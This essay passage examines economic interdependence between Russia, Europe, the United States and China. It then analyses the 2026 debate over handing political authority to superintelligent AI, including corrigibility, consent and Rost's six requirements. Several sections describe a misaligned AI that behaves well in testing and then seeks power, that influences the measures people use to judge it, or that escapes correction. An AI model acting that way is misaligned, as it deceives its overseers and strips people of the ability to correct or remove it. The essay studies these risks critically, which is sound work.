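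Russia then applied its own economic pressure by cutting most of its pipeline gas supplies to Europe, and in August 2022 European gas prices rose to more than ten times their level of two years earlier. But Europeans used less gas and bought more from Norway and the United States. According to the Council of the EU, Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 13 percent in 2025, and in January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the rest by late 2027. Keohane and Nye had distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it adjusts, from vulnerability, the harm that remains afterwards. Europe was very sensitive to the loss of Russian gas but much less vulnerable to it.

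Russia adjusted too, largely by selling its oil to China and India. Its economy grew by more than 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024, before slowing to about 1 percent in 2025. Those figures make the economy look healthier than it is, because a tank counts towards output even if it is destroyed a month later. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Russia's military spending in 2024 at 7.1 percent of GDP. The government's oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter in 2025, partly because of lower oil prices. Sanctions have made the war more expensive, but by the end of 2025 they had not made Putin stop it.

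They have also pushed Russia into the kind of unequal trade dependence that Hirschman described. In 2024 China accounted for about a third of Russia's trade in goods, while Russia accounted for about 4 percent of China's.

Russia's conquest of Ukrainian territory looks like a poor investment. The Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, one of the largest in Europe, was in ruins by the time Russia captured it. Russia also holds the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which once produced about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity but has generated none since September 2022. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion, nearly three times the country's yearly output. Angell would probably have called the war futile, but it would not have surprised him.

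### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China each control something that the other needs. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology.

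The controls have kept chips scarce in China. In June 2025 a senior US official, Jeffrey Kessler, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia, the American market leader, was selling millions. But the controls have also cost American companies sales and given Chinese firms a protected market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the US government restricted a chip the company had designed for China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent of the revenue.

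China exerts economic pressure mainly through rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, missiles and wind turbines. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that China refined 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94 percent of the magnets. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier, and Ford had to stop work at a Chicago plant for a week.

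American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals, not counting finished magnets, were worth about $170 million in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. That small sum did not reflect how vulnerable the United States was to a cutoff. In the summer of 2025, the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software as China released more rare earths. In October, China announced much broader controls and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend several of their newest measures for a year, including China's October controls and an American rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

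### When dependence restrains the stronger side

Mutual dependence can restrain the stronger state even when it is unequal. Suppose a powerful state wants a concession worth 5 to it, and its weaker partner would lose 40 if trade broke off. If the powerful state would lose only 2, it can believably threaten to end trade. If it would lose 20, the partner can reasonably doubt the threat, because the loss would be four times what the concession is worth. This makes the partner much safer, even though it is still twice as dependent on the trade.

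The same calculation explains why Russia's gas trade did not prevent the invasion. Putin evidently wanted Ukraine more than he feared losing European customers, and he may have expected Europe to respond as mildly as it did when he annexed Crimea in 2014. Economic losses also deter a ruler only if they hurt people he depends on. Gazprom, the state gas company, lost about $7 billion in 2023, but its managers could not remove him.

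Restraint also depends on how much of the supply one side controls. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger show that power rises disproportionately as a state gets close to controlling all of it. A standard model of substitution gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose that buyers can switch between suppliers fairly easily (an elasticity of 3) and that other suppliers keep their prices the same. If a state that supplies a share s of some input cuts buyers off, the cost of meeting the same need is multiplied by

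1/√(1 − s)

| Share the state controls (s) | Cost after a cutoff, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.4 |
| 80 percent | 2.2 |
| 95 percent | 4.5 |

Buyers who reduce their dependence on one supplier from 95 to 80 percent halve their costs after a cutoff, even though they still get most of their supply from it. Japan similarly cut its dependence on China for rare earths from about 90 to about 60 percent after China interrupted its supplies in 2010.

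The 2025 truce between the United States and China rested on many of the conditions that were missing between Russia and Europe. Each government could hurt the other's important industries within weeks, neither could replace the lost supplies for years, and the disputed measures were doing each country more harm than they were worth. But both were spending heavily to become less dependent on the other. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the rare-earth company MP Materials and guarantee it a minimum price, while China was subsidising its own chipmakers. Whichever country replaces the other's supplies first will have much less reason to refrain from economic pressure.

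## Whether a superintelligent ruler would escape the objections

Mutual dependence restrains a ruler only while he needs something from other people. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, might eventually need nothing from them. It would also lack many weaknesses of human autocrats, such as aging and having to buy the loyalty of generals. Handover, the deliberate transfer of final authority over society from people to AI systems, would in its full form be the wise-ruler model with a machine as the ruler. People in and around the AI industry argued publicly about handover in 2026.

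### Government as a service

The best-known defence of handover is Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He treats government as a service, which people might reasonably automate if a machine could do it better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander separates this view from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but they think aligned AIs, those that reliably pursue the goals people intended, may serve those interests best if they are in control.

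Supporters often compare government to driving, according to an Axios report (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive less. But a self-driving car still goes where its passenger tells it to, so the comparison has the same flaw as Plato's comparison of a ruler to a ship's pilot. Self-driving cars also make millions of trips, so anyone can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, whereas a country that hands over final authority does so once, with no earlier cases to learn from.

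Others accept a handover to AI out of fear. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a big AI company who would prefer a different future but sees no other option once superintelligence exists. He thought a handover would be much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. Teslo, a scientist and writer, estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. These figures are rough, because she based them on conversations and had lived in San Francisco for three weeks.

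### Five versions

Alexander describes five versions of handover, from limited roles to full authority. He calls them Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In Turkey, Kemalist army officers overthrew elected governments they accused of betraying the republic, and later returned power to civilians. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave everyday politics alone and step in only to protect the constitution. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else.

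Judging by their names, some of these versions are more open to the objections to a wise ruler than others. Voters could dismiss an AI president if the office kept its usual limits. Several AIs in a parliament could outvote one that went wrong, unless they all shared the same fault. A night watchman would leave most decisions to people, but it would have to be stronger than any army to do its job, so people would have to trust it to respect its limits.

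In the last version, nobody sets limits on the AI. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, and wonders how anyone could ever establish that the AI was benevolent.

### Self-determination, inevitability and small coalitions

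Teslo's main objection would hold even if the AI were perfectly kind. People would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. She also sees no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another. A supporter of handover could reply that one voter among a hundred million already has almost no say in a country's direction, and might have more control over their own life under a generous AI. But full handover would remove voters' ability to change course together when enough of them want to.

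Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term futures at OpenAI, said in a Harvard lecture that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will inevitably come to run companies and governments, though they don't agree that this is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He thinks many of his colleagues in the industry have stopped looking for alternatives. He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view and not OpenAI's.

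As evidence, Ball offers the pace of job losses so far. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI systems to believers in this consensus five or ten years ago, they would have expected far more joblessness than there has been. This is a fair point about speed, but slow displacement can still become complete. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. Kulveit and colleagues describe roughly this process, in which nobody chooses to hand anything over.

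Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised a related essay by Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and say so publicly. Alexander opposed making that the main strategy, although Mowshowitz points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. Alexander wanted to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the more safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

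Buterin thinks Plan C is in practice the same as the cruder nationalist case for winning the AI race. In both, one group decides that it is the good side and must win. He argues that AI thinkers around San Francisco have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He prefers methods that would still make the world better if everybody used them. Racing to build the most powerful AI fails this test, because it works just as well for people with bad aims.

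His argument is about who builds the AI, so it doesn't show that an aligned AI would rule badly. But a handover would probably begin with the group that builds the AI, and Alexander's condition that people satisfy themselves about the AI could in practice be met by a few hundred employees of one company. Plato had the same problem with the people who select the philosophers.

### The dispute of November 2026

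On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also reported critics' claim that this would lead people to forfeit free will.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, perhaps on the basis of human values. An old Anthropic slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson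 replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already criticised the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

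Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he considers wrong even where it would be more efficient. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

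The report and the reply conflict less than the headlines suggest, since employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that Amodei's reply matched his earlier public statements, and doubted that the slide had gone through full company approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other company leaders. The economy Amodei imagined fits badly with the distinction between governing and completing a task, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he offered it as one possibility rather than a plan.

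### Whether opponents have an alternative

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accuses the opponents of handover of having no plan of their own. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligent AI is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks company leaders have nothing better to offer but know that people don't want handover, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody will work it out later.

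Barak proposes a more definite alternative, in which people stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems keep far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from endangering the world. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but points out that it requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Mowshowitz is right that rejecting handover is not a plan, but people who keep control can still hand it over later, and once they do they may never get it back. Suppose an AI available today has a 10 percent chance of being a bad ruler, and ten more years of research would halve that chance. Waiting is then safer unless the chance of some other disaster in those years, such as a rival's worse AI taking over, is above about 5 percent. Many people in the industry think that chance is far higher, so they can support early handover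 without trusting the AI very much. An enforceable agreement to slow down would lower the chance of such a disaster, which would weaken their argument more than any defence of democracy could.

### One person with a superintelligence

People could also keep control in a much narrower sense, if one person or a small group commanded a superintelligence that did whatever they told it. The usual view is that this would end terribly, because ruthless people are the most likely to win such power and nobody could restrain them afterwards. The opposite view is that near-total power might make a human ruler better.

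On this view, past rulers behaved badly largely because they were insecure and misinformed. Kings who were overthrown were often killed, so they had reason to attack potential rivals first. Subordinates also deceived rulers. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet province, promised to triple meat deliveries in a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined the province's herds, and killed himself in 1960. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could get an honest answer to any question. He could spend decades thinking about what to do, and the superintelligence would tell him when his critics made a valid point.

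Generosity would also cost the ruler very little. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger and he kept 99 percent of it, the remaining 1 percent would still be ten times the size of today's entire economy. Even someone who cares only slightly about strangers might give that much away.

This is a reasonable argument that such a ruler's subjects would not be poor, but a much weaker one that they would be free. Wealth can't satisfy a ruler's desire to be worshipped or to have everyone follow his religion. He can also tell the superintelligence to flatter him. Power also corrupted the volunteers in Bendahan's experiment, even though nobody was threatening them, which is weak evidence against the idea that insecurity causes bad behaviour.

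The ruler would probably have to win a dangerous struggle before he could feel secure, and he might do permanent harm before he improved. Supporters of such a ruler sometimes accept these risks because they think it would be worse if many rivals had superintelligent systems, since any rival might build new weapons. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the winner to be good.

### Knowledge

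The objection that no ruler can know enough becomes much weaker if the ruler is a superintelligence. A human ruler can make only several hundred decisions a day. An AI running as a million copies, each making one decision a minute, would make 1.44 billion a day, enough for every person on Earth to get one about every six days. The copies would supply much of the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires. They could also watch a foreman's machine, notice a half-empty ship, and keep market prices wherever those worked better than orders.

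A superintelligent ruler would still not know some things. The canner who doesn't know how little tin she could use until the price rises can't tell an AI beforehand, although the AI might work it out before she does. If firms and citizens also have powerful AI, the economy will become harder to predict. The ruler could prevent that by keeping the best AI for itself, but it would then be holding everyone else back to make them easier to govern. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi doubt that even AI as capable as people would make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible.

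Better information doesn't make value conflicts go away. An AI could talk for hours with every resident of a city and learn exactly how much each wants their street repaired. It would still have to decide whose street comes first, and whether to base that on the strength of people's wishes, their needs or the taxes they pay. A superintelligence might find compromises that no council would have thought of. Where no compromise exists, it would have to choose between people's values, as any government does.

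### False reports

An AI ruler would be harder to deceive than Mao was. In 1959 it could have estimated each province's harvest from satellite images instead of asking officials who were competing to impress it, and could have changed the grain quotas within days. It could also read private messages to find out what people thought of it. A benevolent ruler might not want to spy on everyone, but without spying it would have to rely more on what people chose to say, and they might still be afraid to be honest.

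The more serious danger is that the public, rather than the ruler, would be misinformed. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, makes this point in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), noting that a far more capable system could predict and influence the measures people use to judge it. It could do so without lying. If it decides which statistics to collect and explains what they mean, people may have no independent way to learn that a policy has failed. Neither Kuran's citizens nor the Shah knew what other people privately thought. An AI ruler might know everyone's private opinion while each unhappy citizen still believed she was alone.

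### Self-interest

The objection about self-interest barely applies to an aligned AI, which has no use for personal luxury and no heirs to enrich. If it ran its own security, it would have no supporters to pay and could spend its whole budget on the public. This is the strongest argument for preferring it to a human autocrat.

The objection is stronger if the AI is not aligned. An AI that could run factories without people would not even have the stationary bandit's reason to look after them. Rost cites research on how a system might behave well during testing and then pursue other goals once in power. Rost also cites a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for many different goals tend to involve gaining and keeping power. An AI could therefore want power without being greedy, because power would help it achieve its other goals.

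Before the handover, the people who train the AI choose its goals, and they may favour their own company, country or politics without noticing.

### Succession

An AI need not die, so it could avoid succession struggles. But the deaths of autocrats have also ended some very bad policies. Mao died in 1976 at 82, and China's leaders began dismantling his economic system within about two years. Nothing suggests they would have done so if he had lived another century.

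An AI ruler might still have successors, because developers or the AI itself would want to replace old versions with better ones. They would have to test whether each new version shared the last one's aims. With one new version a year and a 99 percent chance of passing on the right aims each time, the chance of a century without a failure is about 37 percent. A system that never changed would avoid this risk but keep its original mistakes.

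### Error correction

A superintelligence would probably correct many of its mistakes quickly. If a new drug harmed people or a road scheme caused traffic jams, it could find out and change course long before a parliament had held hearings. It would be much less likely to notice a mistake in its aims, because it would use those aims to judge the results. If its designers had given too little weight to privacy, for example, it might consider a society with no privacy a success.

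People outside the system would have to catch such errors, but after a full handover they would have no power to act on what they found. Popper's objection therefore still applies. It is stronger here than against human dictators, because even the most secure of them needed guards who might change sides.

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has reasons to resist. Rost describes three ways to get a corrigible superintelligence. It might truly value accepting correction, which requires solving the alignment problem first. Physical or technical restraints might hold it however clever it is, but nobody has shown how to build them. Or it might be too weak to escape, in which case it isn't the superintelligence that people wanted to put in charge. Rost adds that it might conclude that it should accept correction because it needs people's trust,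 but this offers little security, since it could later conclude the opposite.

His historical comparison is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. By tradition, he ended the military crisis in sixteen days and went back to his farm. Rome's later dictators included Sulla and Caesar, who showed less restraint. Cincinnatus also lived among people whose good opinion he valued and who could have punished him for staying on.

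The lack of error correction doesn't automatically make handover a bad bet. In the earlier example in which voters removed bad rulers after four years, the country still spent a third of its time under them. An AI with a 10 percent chance of being a bad ruler does better on average, even if nobody can ever remove it:

| Over 300 years | Elected rulers | Permanent AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Average time under bad rule | 100 years | 30 years |
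| Longest spell under one bad ruler | 4 years | 300 years |
| Chance that the whole period is bad | Almost none | 10 percent |

Judged only by the average, the AI is the better choice, but the table assumes that all bad rulers are equally bad. An AI that nobody can remove could do far more harm than a president with a four-year term and a hostile parliament. The 10 percent figure is also invented. No one knows how to measure the real one, and the people best placed to estimate it work for companies that would gain from a low estimate.

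### Consent

More intelligence doesn't answer the objection about consent. Estlund's point that being right doesn't make someone the boss applies to a machine as much as to an expert. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted to build machines to replace people, and thinks people wouldn't vote for it given the chance.

A referendum would partly answer the objection about consent. If most people in the world, well informed and under no pressure, voted for an AI government that they could dismiss every ten years, it would have a better claim to consent than many present governments have. A permanent handover is different because the voters would also be deciding for people not yet born, who could never reverse the decision. An AI that helped with the campaign could also be so persuasive that the result would be weak evidence of what voters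 had wanted beforehand.

The smaller handovers might avoid this problem if people could really take the power back. But each successful use of AI would make that harder. Rost expects legislatures to give a high-performing AI one area after another, and expects a crisis to justify further powers that people approve afterwards. The AI could also point out, correctly, that problems in its own area depend on decisions in others. Voters might approve every step and still end up with a government they would have rejected at the start. By the time they wanted the power back, they would also have had little practice at governing themselves.

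### Six requirements for an AI authority

Rost also tested AI rule against six requirements that he took mostly from theories of government. He deliberately chose a modest case, a single superintelligent system with authority over one area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or abolish it and must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He finds structural failures, which no particular way of building the system would avoid, on four of the six requirements:

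| Requirement | What it demands | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Nobody has unchecked power to interfere in people's lives | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Limited scope | Higher authorities do only what lower ones can't | Structural failure; better design might help |
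| Resilience | The wider system survives if one part fails | Structural failure; better design might help |
| Accountability | Overseers can demand answers and impose penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that someone keeps secret from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a computer score of the risk that a defendant would reoffend, though the scoring method was secret, as long as they received warnings about the score's limits. The company that made the program could have revealed how it worked. A superintelligence might be unable to explain its reasoning to anyone, and Rost thinks this is likely if its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't.

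The requirement of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By the same standard, a perfectly benevolent AI dominates people if they can't effectively challenge it.

Rost also argues that checks which normally fail separately would begin to fail together. If a central bank is secretive, for example, a legislature can still question its governor and decline to reappoint him. Suppose each of three checks has a 10 percent chance of failing. If they are independent, all three fail in one case in a thousand. If they all rely on the same overseers understanding what the system is doing, all three may fail in one case in ten.

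One objection to Rost's framework is that it assumes its conclusion. It requires that citizens be able to follow a ruler's reasons, then applies that requirement to a ruler whose reasons are assumed to be beyond them. Rost replies that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not do. He adds that stating the assumption openly is useful, because political theorists have always taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

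Rost's first reply isn't enough, because a test can distinguish well between central banks and courts and still guarantee that a superintelligence fails. He calls a gap in ability "radical" once it is wide enough to break the checks that work on human institutions, so the claim that a radical gap breaks those checks is close to true by definition. He doesn't show that a real superintelligence would create such a gap in every area.

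The four failures also depend on different assumptions. The resilience failure follows largely from his choice to study a single AI, and he accepts that several AIs checking one another might avoid it. The limited-scope failure rests on a prediction about how legislatures and voters will behave, which could be wrong. The other two count as failures only under particular theories of legitimacy and freedom. Alexander, who treats government as a service, could reject both theories and judge government by its results.

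Rost thinks the strongest defence of AI government is that people can judge it by its results. He replies that they still need some way to measure those results, and that if the gap between them and the AI is radical, only the AI might know whether the measures capture what people care about. This is too strong for ordinary matters. A patient who knows no surgery can tell whether she can walk again, and people can tell whether they have enough to eat and whether the police leave them alone. They would have much more trouble judging a policy whose harm took fifty years to appear, or knowing what they might have had under a different government. So it makes sense, as Rost also suggests, to limit an AI's authority to areas where people can judge the outcome, which would rule out asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.
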